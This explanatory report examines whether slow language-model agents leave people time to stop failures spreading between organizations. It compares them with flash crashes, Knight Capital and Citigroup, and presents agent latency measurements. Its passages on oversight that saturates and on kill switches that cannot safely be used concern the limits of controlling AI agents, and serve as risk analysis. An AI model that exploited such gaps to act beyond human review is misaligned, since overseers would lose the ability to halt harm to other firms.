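# Whether slow language-model agents make failures across organizations slower than trading crashes

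## The question, the two answers and the terms they use

A *language-model agent* is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out through software tools and reads the result. Companies already use such agents to process documents, answer customers and write software. As their suppliers, customers and banks do the same, agents from different organizations start to deal with one another, and one agent's mistake can become another's input. Automated trading has had failures of this sort. In a *flash crash*, such as the one in US shares in 2010, market prices fall deeply and largely recover within minutes, as trading programs react to one another faster than anyone can follow. Language-model agents are much slower than trading programs, but people disagree about whether that would leave time to stop a failure spreading between organizations.

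In an invented case, a supplier of pump parts lets an agent manage its price list. At nine one morning, the agent reads a cost sheet, mistakes the price of one seal for the price of a carton of fifty, and lists $600 cartons at $12. The purchasing agents of three hundred customers watch the list and order heavily. The carrier's agent receives a surge of bookings, reserves trucks and turns other shippers away. The bank's agent checks that each invoice matches its order and releases the payment. The supplier's agent makes the only error, and the other agents all do what their owners set them up to do.

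Agents do misprice things. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of an office vending machine, where it repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost. The buyers were office staff and the losses were trivial. The pump case differs because it harms other organizations. The shippers whom the carrier turned away lose their trucks, even though they never saw the wrong price. This is a *cross-organization failure*, which begins with one organization's agents and harms other organizations, directly or through their agents.

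One round of reading, deciding and acting is a *step*. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes the same loop as planning, acting and observing. The time one step takes, from input to action, is its *latency*. Suppose the purchasing agents have a latency of 20 seconds. An agent's *decision cycle* is the time between one decision and the next, including any waiting. A purchasing agent that looks at the price list every five minutes therefore has a decision cycle of five minutes, even though each step takes only 20 seconds.

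*Throughput*, the number of actions per second that all the agents take together, depends on how many agents there are, unlike the previous two quantities. Three hundred purchasing agents on a five-minute cycle take one action per second on average. If a price alert wakes all of them and they then work without pause, they take fifteen per second, although no single agent has become quicker. Describing spread also requires the *reproduction number*, a term from epidemiology, which here means the average number of further agents that one affected agent affects in one decision cycle. If each purchasing agent sets off one booking agent and one payment agent, the reproduction number at that stage is two.

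### The intervention window

The supplier's staff want to know how long they have. Call this the *intervention window*, W:

W = T_irreversible − (T_detect + T_decide + T_reach)

T_irreversible is the time from the original error until nobody can undo the harm. If the payments in the pump case settle by 9:20 and no one can recall them afterwards, it is 20 minutes. T_detect is the time until a person notices that something is wrong. It is eight minutes here, because the sales manager sees the order count at 9:08. T_decide is the time people then need to settle what is happening and what to do, such as whether this is a promotion that marketing forgot to mention and who may take down the price list. The example allows five minutes for this. T_reach is the time that decision takes to affect the systems doing the damage.

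The last term depends on what the supplier is trying to stop. The supplier can cut off its own agent in two minutes, which leaves W = 20 − (8 + 5 + 2) = 5 minutes. But that doesn't stop the orders that customers, the carrier and the bank are already processing, which the supplier can only try to stop by telephone. If the calls take 40 minutes, W = 20 − (8 + 5 + 40) = −33 minutes, and people intervene after the money has gone.

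Reid and colleagues base their framework on this difference in reach. An organization that governs every agent can act on the whole system alone. Organizations that share a platform under agreed rules each give up that power, and the open internet may have no central authority. They argue that some failures emerge from interactions that no single organization's controls can reach. For those failures, T_reach may have no finite value.

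Even a party that holds the switch may hesitate to use it. The economist Jon Danielsson's slides *AI and financial stability* (2025), which draw on his work with Uthemann, list reasons why authorities cannot simply turn AI systems off as they would suspend trading: other systems depend on them to function, a shutdown might cause more disruption than it prevents, and several AIs interact across institutions. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record a similar worry among bankers and technologists who advise the UK authorities, who gave the example of a kill switch that shuts off a faulty system but also blocks payments across the financial system. These concerns rest on reasoning rather than measurement. If they are right, they lengthen T_decide as well as T_reach, because whoever holds such a switch will want to be sure before using it.

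In the formula, T_irreversible depends on which harm one means, because harm usually builds up. The first payment may settle at 9:02 and the last at 9:20, so the window can close for the first while it is still open for the last. The agents' speed directly affects only T_irreversible. The other terms depend mostly on people, their monitoring and their access to other people's systems.

### The argument from latency

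None of the officials and researchers cited here defends the view that slow agents leave enough time. It is a natural inference all the same, and it deserves to be put as strongly as possible:

1. Serious harm across organizations needs many steps in sequence. An error has to pass from the supplier to its customers, then to the carrier and the bank, and at each organization an agent must read it, decide and act.
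2. Each step takes seconds or more.
3. So the time until the harm is irreversible is at least the number of steps in the chain multiplied by the latency of each, which comes to minutes or hours.
4. People can detect a failure, decide what to do and reach the system within minutes.
5. Therefore the intervention window is usually positive.

Premise 2 rests on a speed gap of more than two million to one. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, put high-frequency trading at under 0.0001 seconds per action and measured over 240 seconds per decision for TradingAgents, a popular open-source system in which several language-model agents debate each trade. Ten such decisions in a row take at least 40 minutes, while ten high-frequency trades take about a thousandth of a second. A defender of the premise can add that business between companies has its own delays. Goods have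 to move, some payments settle overnight, and each handover between firms gives someone a chance to notice an absurd figure.

Published reassurance tends to rest on something other than the slowness of the agents. An unsigned opinion piece on Advisor Perspectives, a site for financial advisers, argues that unleashing AI on markets need not be as scary as it sounds, partly because automatic circuit breakers can give people time to step in. A circuit breaker is a *fast path*, a fixed rule that halts an agent's actions without waiting for the language model or a person. Anyone who relies on one partly concedes that people would otherwise step in too late.

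Two other views are close to this argument. At the February meeting of the Bank of England's consortium, some members asked whether AI-driven market scenarios pose any risk that algorithmic trading does not already pose. Others answered that AI brings non-determinism and effects of scale. Someone who doubts that the risk is new can still think both technologies dangerous. In *Selling Spirals*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2024) singles out speed as what distinguishes algorithmic trading from the panics of human traders. Frazier does not conclude from this that slower machines are safer, though a reader might, and one of his own examples fits poorly with that conclusion. After a typing error in an earnings report from the ride-hailing company Lyft, algorithms rushed to buy and the shares rose 60 per cent. The episode ended when people noticed the mistake, although the algorithms were as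 fast as before.

### The reply

Critics can accept premise 2 in full and dispute premise 1, because the many actions that harm may require can happen at the same time. In the pump case, 300 purchasing agents can each take a single step at once, and 20 seconds later the supplier owes 300 customers goods at a fiftieth of their price. Wang and Saxena report this pattern in a simulated market, where one fake headline caused a crash in every run with 400 agents. Each agent sold its whole position in one order, and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle.

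A long latency is of limited help here because nothing visible happens in the market while the agents deliberate. Four minutes of deliberation give warning only to someone who already knows that the headline is false. Wang and Saxena treat slowness as a weakness, because a slow agent trades on stale prices and, if it is also responsible for cutting losses, cuts them late. None of the 15 published trading designs they reviewed describes a fast path.

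Agents act simultaneously only if something synchronizes them, and the usual candidate is a shared signal. In the speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned that agents that respond alike to the same prompts or triggers could amplify volatility when markets are under stress. She also said that, for now, trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. Frazier discusses a related prediction that Gary Gensler made in 2023, when he was chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Gensler predicted that after some future crisis, people would find that everyone had relied on one model or one data aggregator. Breeden also points to a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI in finance, which the Financial Stability Board, a body that coordinates financial authorities across countries, opened in June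 2026.

The economist Tyler Cowen disputes the premise that agents will behave alike. As Frazier reports his view, trading approaches will diversify as the number of models grows, so more AI may make a crash less likely. If he is right, agents will disagree more often and a false signal will move fewer of them at once. This seems a fair point about judgements, such as what a headline implies for a share price. It applies less to plain facts that agents take from a shared source. Customers could run their purchasing agents on twenty different models, and every agent would still read $12. Members of the Bank of England's consortium similarly observed in February that shared dependencies can produce correlated failures within and between firms even where the underlying models differ.

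The number of counterparties also matters. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, included "Cascading Failures" in its list for agents. The announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), described false signals that cascaded through automated pipelines "with escalating impact". SC Media's *OWASP guides defenders on the new risks posed by AI agents*, an article produced in partnership with OWASP, gives a fuller account. In this account, an initial defect spreads across connected agents and workflows, crosses from one customer's systems into another's, and sets up feedback loops that repeat the unsafe action, with compromises spreading faster than people can reason about them. Neither text measures how long this takes, but they describe a mechanism by which an agent with many counterparties can have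 a high reproduction number. A failure then needs only a few cycles to become large, however long each cycle lasts.

Critics also dispute premise 4, more because of the number of agents than their speed. In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, Tom Davenport (2026) argues that a person can stay in the loop only with a small group of agents, "perhaps fewer than ten", and wants large swarms outlawed. The figure is his judgement, and he cites no experiment for it. But the concern applies under almost any assumption about latency, since 1,200 agents that each take an hour per step will together produce an action every three seconds on average. Reid and colleagues list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures they examine. Breeden considers it "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a human in the loop for all agent actions. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that intermittent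 oversight does not equip European regulators to intervene in what agents do.

The critics all compare how much all the agents do in one cycle with how much a few people can check. Defenders of the latency argument instead measure how long one agent takes to act.

### "Slower than a trading crash" and "slow enough to stop"

The claim that agent failures are slower than trading crashes is separate from the claim that they are slow enough to stop, and evidence for one need not support the other. The first claim requires comparing T_irreversible for the two kinds of failure, and the second requires comparing T_irreversible with the time that people need. The pump failure took 20 minutes to become irreversible, which is very long by the standards of high-frequency trading, but the supplier still could not reach the bank in time. An automatic halt, on the other hand, may contain a failure that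 is far too fast for any person to stop.

Whether an agent seems slow also depends on what it is compared with. In February, members of the Bank of England's consortium worried that agents may "compress decision-making latency" and so strain kill switches and circuit breakers. That worry makes more sense when the agent is compared with the purchasing clerk it replaces than with a trading algorithm. The clerk might have taken an hour over the order and asked a colleague whether $12 could be right, and most firms developed their escalation procedures for people working at that pace.

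A slower failure also doesn't always leave people a longer window. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June distinguish contagion that unfolds within minutes, after an outage at a shared provider, from contagion caused by correlated errors that spread gradually and may show up only when someone compares firms. In gradual contagion T_irreversible is long, but T_detect may be longer still. If the supplier's agent had set its prices 3 per cent too low instead of 98 per cent, nobody would have seen a flood of orders at 9:08. The customers' agents would have shifted their business to the supplier over several months, its competitors' agents might have cut their prices to match, and each firm's figures would have seemed normal on their own.

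## How much time past trading crashes left for people to act

Most past trading crashes lasted for minutes. They are still the usual example of a failure too fast for people to act on, because the programs involved can place a single order in well under a thousandth of a second. Regulators have reconstructed several of these crashes closely enough to show when staff could have noticed, when they did notice, and what ended the damage.

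### The crash of 6 May 2010

Staff of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) spent almost five months on *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary, which describes the afternoon of the crash almost minute by minute.

Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the Dow Jones index had lost about 2.5 per cent. Standing buy orders for E-Minis, which are futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion. A mutual fund company then started a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The company set the program to target 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless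 of price or time.

High-frequency firms bought many of these contracts and soon resold them, often to one another, which raised the volume. The program responded to the higher volume by selling faster, although longer-term buyers had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier sales. The afternoon then ran as follows:

- 2:32 p.m.: The sell program starts.
- 2:41 to 2:44: High-frequency firms sell off about 2,000 contracts that they had accumulated, and the E-Mini falls about 3 per cent in four minutes.
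- 2:45:13 to 2:45:27: The same firms trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price drops another 1.7 per cent.
- 2:45:28: The exchange's software pauses E-Mini trading for five seconds.
- 2:45:33: Trading resumes, and the price steadies and soon climbs.
- About 2:51: The sell program ends.
- About 3:00: Most shares are back at ordinary prices.
- After the close: The exchanges agree to cancel more than 20,000 trades.

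The speed of the crash depends on which part is timed. CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, testified that the last plunge before the pause took about half a second, too little time for anyone to react, as sales of 1,100 contracts pushed the price down by more than 1 per cent. But the steep part of the fall lasted four and a half minutes, and the price reached its lowest point more than 13 minutes after the sell program started. That was long enough, in principle, for someone at the mutual fund company to see what the program was doing and switch it off. Instead, the program ran to the end, selling about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and the remaining 40,000 in the next six minutes or so, while prices were rising again. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts of a similar order, using manual trading and algorithms that, unlike this program, considered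 price and time.

An automatic five-second pause in trading ended the fall in the futures market. That was too short for a committee to meet or even for a telephone call, but long enough for selling pressure to ease and buyers to return. The circuit breakers that would have halted the whole market never triggered.

In the share market, it was sensible for each firm to pause and give its staff time to think, but together the pauses helped to empty the market of buyers. At about 2:45, many firms' trading systems paused themselves so that traders and risk managers could work out whether the prices were real or the product of bad data, whether the exchanges would later cancel trades, and whether a catastrophe had happened that they hadn't heard about. Some firms then offered worse prices, and a significant number left the market altogether. Others switched to manual trading, couldn't keep up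 with a nearly tenfold rise in volume, and had to limit themselves to some of their usual securities. With so many buyers gone, the only bids left for some sell orders were "stub quotes", placeholder prices as low as one cent that market makers post to meet a duty to quote.

Halting trading on one venue also left others open. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in Procter & Gamble and Accenture, but according to a separate review by CME Group, orders moved to other venues and the prices kept falling. Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54, nearly two and a half minutes after the futures pause. Schapiro (2010), then the SEC's chairman, testified that the Dow recovered just as abruptly, regaining 543 points in about a minute and a half. It closed 3.2 per cent down.

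The exchanges later voided 20,761 trades in 326 securities, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments*. For those trades, T_irreversible in the window formula was hours, although the crash took minutes. The exchanges voided only trades at least 60 per cent away from earlier prices, so an investor who sold at half price had no remedy. A notice in the Federal Register, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; BATS Exchange, Inc.; NASDAQ OMX BX, Inc* (2010), called the process "not sufficiently clear or transparent". The uncertainty also did harm during the crash, because a firm that bought at a very low price and resold at a higher one risked the exchange cancelling only one of the two trades.

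People still argue about what caused the crash. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulation that the CFTC said had contributed to it. The times above are the same whatever the cause.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The mutual fund company's program ran as instructed, but the software at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US listed shares, was faulty. The SEC's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes the error in detail. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

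Knight had written new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was to open on 1 August. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers that routed orders to the market, and nobody checked. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg, which was still present on the eighth server. Power Peg originally stopped sending orders once it had filled the customer's request, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter that triggered the stop and did not retest the function. The eighth server therefore kept buying and selling after customers' requests had been filled.

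The router produced over 4 million executed trades from 212 small customer orders in about 45 minutes. That is roughly 1,500 trades a second, or one every 0.7 milliseconds. (The SEC press release gives the figure as 4 million orders, while the SEC's order gives it as 4 million executions from "millions" of orders.) Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold short another $3.15 billion. It eventually lost more than $460 million.

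The harm extended to other firms. In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades while the price moved by over 10 per cent. Other investors in these stocks got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have, depending on whether they were buying or selling.

From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent Knight staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Someone who understood the first message would have had almost an hour and a half to act before the market opened at 9:30 and the damage began. But Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

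Senior staff also saw a large position building up in one account as soon as the market opened. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen didn't display limits or give automatic alerts, and it fell behind when volumes were high. Because the account collected trades from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the position came from. They looked for the fault while the router was still trading. At one point they tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made matters worse because it left the old Power Peg code active on all eight.

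In the window formula, T_detect was close to zero, if detection means seeing that something was badly wrong. T_reach should have been short too, since Knight owned the router. Deciding took up most of the 45 minutes. The SEC faulted the firm for having no clear guidance on when technology staff should disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Such guidance matters because someone who disconnects a major broker on a hunch will have to justify it if the hunch is wrong.

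### Citigroup's mistaken order of 2 May 2022

A trader at Citigroup's London broker meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed the figure into the wrong field, which created an order for $444 billion. Two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), fined the firm a total of about £62 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describe the error.

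At 8:56 a.m. a pop-up window showed the trader 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and they removed $248 billion of the order. The trader overrode the other warnings. A second window then showed the remaining total of about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount, and the trader clicked "OK". After further automatic blocks, $189 billion went to an algorithm that was supposed to sell it gradually over the rest of the day.

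Within five minutes of a Citigroup trader's mistaken order, an index of European shares outside Britain was just over 4 per cent below its previous close. The regulators say only that the order "coincided" with the fall. Staff at Citigroup made internal enquiries and checked newswires to find out why prices were moving. The trader noticed the mistake at 9:10, 14 minutes after placing the order, and cancelled what was left. Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares by then and lost $48 million.

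The teams responsible for monitoring orders did worse than the trader. The team that normally monitored orders like this one was short-staffed because of leave and had handed over to another desk at 8:48, eight minutes before the error. According to the PRA, the covering desk failed to react to 284 alerts. A separate risk team saw only 8 of the 234 notices of suspended orders because its system filtered out the rest. That team e-mailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the cancellation, got no reply and followed up four hours later.

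This case gives the latency argument some support, because the algorithm was deliberately slow and had sold less than 1 per cent of the $189 billion when the trader stepped in. Automatic controls also limited the sales by suspending 242 individual orders worth $163 billion in the meantime. The simplest safeguard, a hard block on the total value of an order, would have needed no monitoring. The FCA notes that Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had such a block since 2013, while the London desk had none.

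### Two false reports

In August 2000, a fake press release announced bad news about Emulex, a maker of computer networking equipment. The company lost $2.2 billion of market value in 16 minutes, according to Wang and Saxena. Nasdaq then halted trading in the shares. When Wang and Saxena tested three language models on the same press release, all three sold their whole position.

The Emulex crash is more relevant here than its size suggests because it happened in 2000, when people still made most decisions to buy or sell a share. A person needs at least several seconds to read a headline and place an order, about as long as a language-model agent needs for a step. The price still collapsed within 15 minutes. Many investors read the same story and each had to act only once, so none needed the speed of a trading algorithm.

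A similar hoax hit a much more automated market on 23 April 2013. Hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP) news agency and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow fell by more than 140 points, or about 1 per cent, within a few minutes. It recovered within a few more minutes, after the AP and the White House denied the story. This was an unusually easy case for human intervention because people at the White House knew at once that there had been no explosions, and reporters were already in the building. A false claim about a company's accounts can take far longer to refute.

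### Price spikes that last less than a second

Some market failures are too short for people to respond to. Johnson and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt Rise of New Machine Ecology Beyond Human Response Time*, searched records of US share trading from 2006 to 2011 for sudden crashes and spikes. They counted any case in which a price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction, by more than 0.8 per cent in total, within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520, an average of more than ten per trading day. A person might notice such an event as it happened but could hardly decide what to do about it in time.

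Despite these thousands of events, the US market had only one flash crash on the scale of May 2010 in the same five years. Johnson and colleagues found many of the events in bank shares before the 2008 financial crisis and suspected a connection, but the timing alone cannot establish one.

The SEC brought a case against the broker Merrill Lynch over erroneous orders that made some share prices plummet and then recover within seconds, Markets Media reported. Shares in the oil company Anadarko Petroleum briefly fell 99 per cent. Merrill Lynch limited the size of orders, but it had set one limit at 5 million shares for a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day. The harm was probably small compared with Knight's because very little trading fits into a few seconds, even at machine speed, though anyone who sold at the bottom still had reason to complain.

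### The cases side by side

Regulators record how long a failure lasts much more carefully than how long a single order takes. Any trading rate in the table is an average calculated from totals.

| Case | Time per order | Duration of the damage | Time to detection | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US market, 6 May 2010 | Not recorded; high-frequency firms traded about 1,800 contracts a second near the bottom | 4.5 minutes of steep fall; most prices normal by about 3:00 p.m. | About half a second into the last plunge, by exchange software | Five-second automatic pause in futures; returning buyers in shares |
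| Knight Capital, 2012 | About 0.7 milliseconds per executed trade | 45 minutes | Almost none: staff saw positions build at the open, after 97 unread e-mails | Knight stopped the router |
| Citigroup, 2022 | Not recorded; algorithm set to sell over a whole day | 14 minutes | About 14 minutes, by the trader; 35 minutes, by the monitoring team | Automatic blocks on most of the order; the trader cancelled the rest |
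| Emulex, 2000 | Seconds or more, since people made most decisions | 16 minutes | Not recorded | Trading halt |
| False AP report, 2013 | Not recorded | A few minutes | A few minutes | Public denial |
| Spikes in Johnson and colleagues | Small fractions of a second | Under 1.5 seconds | Too short for people | Usually no human action |

All the large losses took minutes to build up, even though some of the machines were acting in under a thousandth of a second. The table gives no sign that the duration of a failure rises in proportion to the time each action takes, so a defender of the latency argument can't use these cases to show that slower agents would leave people longer still. Knight's router was the fastest system whose speed can be worked out, but its failure lasted the longest because staff needed 45 minutes to stop it.

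Slower actions can still reduce the damage. If Knight's router had been a thousand times slower, it would have made about 4,000 trades in those 45 minutes instead of 4 million, and the loss might have been minor for the firm. A slower router would have helped because one system was making all the trades, one after another. Slower trading would have done little for Emulex, where many sellers were acting at once and each was already slow.

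Having minutes to act also helped people less than it might seem. Knight had 97 early messages and Citigroup had hundreds of alerts, but nobody acted on either in time. The trader who caught Citigroup's error had also made it, and was presumably best placed to recognize it. In a failure that crosses organizations, the staff who see the damage first may work for a different company from the one that caused it.

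These cases are few and selected. They are famous because they were large or strange, and regulators write at length about controls that failed. A broker whose clerk spots a misplaced decimal point after 30 seconds gets no enforcement notice, so we can't use the table to estimate how often people step in successfully. The cases also all come from share and futures markets, where an exchange can halt trading for everyone within seconds and sometimes cancel trades after the close. A supplier whose agent has sold seals at a fiftieth of their price has no exchange that can halt or cancel the sales.

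## How fast language-model agents act, and how many act at once

The latency argument assumes that each step of a language-model agent takes seconds or more. Researchers timed many agents in 2025 and 2026, and nearly all the timings fit that assumption. But the length of a step poorly predicts how much an agent can do in a minute, and it doesn't indicate how many agents are working at once.

### Where the time in a step goes

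A language model writes its reply one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. *Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing* (2026) models an agent's working time as a sum:

latency = time to first token + (output tokens ÷ generation speed) + time for tool calls

The time to first token is the delay before the reply starts. A tool call is a request to other software, such as a search engine or a supplier's ordering system. Suppose a purchasing agent has a time to first token of one second, writes 300 tokens at 100 tokens per second, and then makes two tool calls of one second each. Its step takes 1 + 3 + 2 = 6 seconds.

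Real steps often take about five seconds. *Held While Waiting* (2026) reports a test on 3 September 2026 in which 50 calls to Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, took a median of 4.23 seconds, with replies of varying length. Thirty calls to two public web services, which stood in for tools, took a median of 0.97 seconds. A step with one call of each kind would therefore take about five seconds, though the same paper found shorter waits among agents in actual use.

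In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), three versions of Alibaba's freely downloadable Qwen model took 2.4 to 4.5 seconds to write each reply, at 70 to 127 tokens per second. Running tools, mostly to execute code, took more than half of the total time, so the agents completed only six or seven steps a minute. For *Earth-Agent* (2025), a system that analyses observations of the Earth, the totals work out to 9 to 16 seconds per tool call, most of it spent running the model.

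Tool calls vary much more in duration than model calls. On a test of difficult web searches in *SPORK* (2026), half of the tool calls finished within 1.19 seconds, but one in twenty took about 70 seconds or longer. The commands that coding agents ran in *AgentCgroup* (2026) differed in duration by a factor of about a thousand.

Studies also differ on whether the model or its tools take up more of an agent's time, because the agents they measured did different work. The model took 71 to 98 per cent of the time in *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026). In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), a virtual desktop took over 70 per cent of the time of an agent that operated a screen, and experiments took 90 per cent of a research agent's time. An agent has to wait for the results of an experiment but hardly waits when it looks up a figure. Coding agents in *AgentCgroup* spent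 31 to 48 per cent of each task starting up.

The closest comparison to purchasing or payments is probably a test in *SPORK* that used company databases. Tools took only 16 per cent of the time in that test, even with a simulated delay of two seconds. If that is typical, the model is the slow part of a purchasing agent, and a faster model would speed up the agent considerably.

Many systems also split a task among several agents, and the messages between them add delay. Ten of the 15 trading designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed have this extra delay. The messaging alone may add little. *DynAMO* (2026) tested a team of agents for asset management and found that they spent very little time waiting for one another, even when they worked in parallel. The model calls and the software that coordinated them took about 91 per cent of the time. A message travels almost instantly, but the agent that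 receives it needs its own model call to read it and respond. The agents in that test all belonged to one system. A message to another company's agent may sit unread until that agent next checks for messages.

### The 240-second figure

The TradingAgents software is far slower than any of these, taking more than 240 seconds per decision. Wang and Saxena took the median of five full runs of the released version. They call this a lower bound because they chose the fastest configuration, with the smallest model the software supports and the shortest reasoning. Someone trading real money would presumably pick a more capable model and wait longer.

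The bound applies to TradingAgents, not to language-model agents in general. The four minutes include many model calls, because each trade passes through analysts, researchers, a trader and a risk team. A single agent that reads a headline and places an order could finish in about five seconds. It would still be about fifty thousand times slower than high-frequency trading, compared with more than two million times slower for TradingAgents. Running the same models on faster servers would also lower the bound.

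Wang and Saxena took their figures for other kinds of trading from earlier literature. They give the reaction time each style needs as under 0.1 seconds for algorithmic trading in general, about one second for trading within the day, and about ten seconds for daily or swing trading, in which people typically hold shares for days. By that standard, a five-second agent is already quick enough for many ordinary investors, and certainly for someone buying pump parts.

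### Agents that use a computer or write code

Some agents operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person does. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) examined two leading agents of this kind on OSWorld, a set of 369 desktop tasks, and traced most of the delay to model calls for planning, reflection and judging. It also compared 16 agents with the routes that people had worked out for each task, and found that even the best agents took significantly more steps. *UI-CUBE* (2025) found that agents needed 1.5 to 3.3 times as many steps as people on simple tasks.

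*cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 50 of the OSWorld tasks, all on identical virtual machines. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, took 89.5 seconds per task at its low reasoning setting and scored 90.8 per cent. It sent its actions in about six batches per task, or one every 15 seconds. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, also at a low setting, acted more often, taking a step about every nine seconds, but it needed 56 steps and 492 seconds per task and scored 33.6 per cent. It kept repeating actions that had failed, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text with key combinations.

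When Aggarwal and colleagues let the Gemini model reason more, it wrote over twice as much text but finished in 268 seconds, because it made fewer useless moves. Wang and Saxena's lower bound relies on the idea that less reasoning means a quicker decision, which is plausible for TradingAgents but evidently not true of every agent.

Shortening the wait between an action and the next screenshot didn't make the agent faster either. Screen-operating agents typically wait two or three seconds. When Aggarwal and colleagues cut this to between 2 and 28 milliseconds, GPT-6 Astra's average time per task rose from 89.5 to 99 seconds. The screenshots now arrived before menus and windows had opened, so the agent saw no change and spent extra time waiting and requesting another screenshot.

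Anthropic has published how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works before it stops or a person intervenes. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives the median as about 45 seconds. The longest stretches, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. At the Qwen agents' pace of six steps a minute, 45 minutes would be 270 steps without a person intervening. Anthropic observed that the increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Users may have become more willing to leave the agent alone.

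### Whether agents are getting faster

Newer agents can finish the same tasks much sooner. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a later model in the same family as Gemini 3 Flash Preview, took 127 seconds per OSWorld task at its low setting, about a quarter of the earlier model's time, and scored 91.6 per cent. Aggarwal and colleagues found that fast agents generate fewer tokens rather than generating them faster. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 took 141 seconds to reach a score that GPT-6 Astra reached in 90, and wrote 3.5 times as much text.

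A company could also run the same model on faster chips, but this would shorten only the part of a step in which the model is working. The largest Qwen model spent 4.5 seconds of a nearly ten-second step writing, so if it wrote ten times as fast, the step would still take almost six seconds. The purchasing agent in the earlier example would speed up more, with its six-second step falling to 2.4 seconds if the model both started and wrote ten times as fast. The two tool calls would take up most of that time, so getting the step well below a second would also require the supplier's ordering system to respond faster.

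Some of the most capable models have become slower. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took 108 seconds to produce its first token, according to *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents*. The model always reasons before it answers, which presumably explains much of the delay. A firm that wants careful agents may therefore get slower ones, at least for difficult decisions.

The measurements cover different things, so only a rough comparison is possible. Several of the times below are averages calculated from totals.

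| System | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, in *Held While Waiting* | One model call and one tool call | About 5 seconds |
| Three Qwen models, in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* | One step, including running code | 8 to 10 seconds |
| *Earth-Agent* with three models | Model and tool time per tool call | 9 to 16 seconds |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, in Aggarwal and colleagues | One step on a desktop | About 9 seconds |
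| GPT-6 Astra, in Aggarwal and colleagues | One batch of actions on a desktop | About 15 seconds |
| Claude Fable 5 | The delay before the reply starts | 108 seconds |
| TradingAgents, in Wang and Saxena | One trading decision by a team of agents | Over 240 seconds |

### Scripts and schedules

An agent can take several actions without thinking before each one. At its highest tested setting, GPT-6 Astra took 127 seconds per desktop task when it could send several actions in one reply. When Aggarwal and colleagues limited it to one action per reply, it took 183 seconds per task and got the same score.

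An agent saves far more time when it writes a program. If the supplier's agent had to reprice 5,000 parts one by one, at ten seconds per step, it would take almost 14 hours. A sensible agent would instead spend ten seconds writing a short script. At 100 updates per second, the script would run for 50 seconds, so the whole job would take a minute, or 12 milliseconds per part. If the sales manager noticed after five minutes that the prices were wrong, the script would already have mispriced all 5,000 parts, compared with 30 if the agent had been changing them one by one.

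If one model step takes L seconds and starts n actions, which ordinary software then carries out in t seconds each, the average time per action is L/n + t seconds. As n grows, the model's slowness matters less, and the speed depends more on the software and on how many requests the receiving system accepts.

Software of this kind already exists in finance. Of the seven trading systems whose code Wang and Saxena examined, two run model-written code directly on the user's machine, without a protected environment. None of the seven can place real orders as released. Someone would have to connect them to a market first, so they are not evidence of agents trading at machine speed.

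A script speeds up only the organization that runs it. The supplier's agent can post 5,000 wrong prices in a minute, but each customer's agent still needs a model call to read them and decide what to buy. This supports the latency argument where every organization in the chain uses an agent, but less so where the next organization uses ordinary software. The bank in the pump case could match invoices to orders with a few lines of fixed code, which would take milliseconds.

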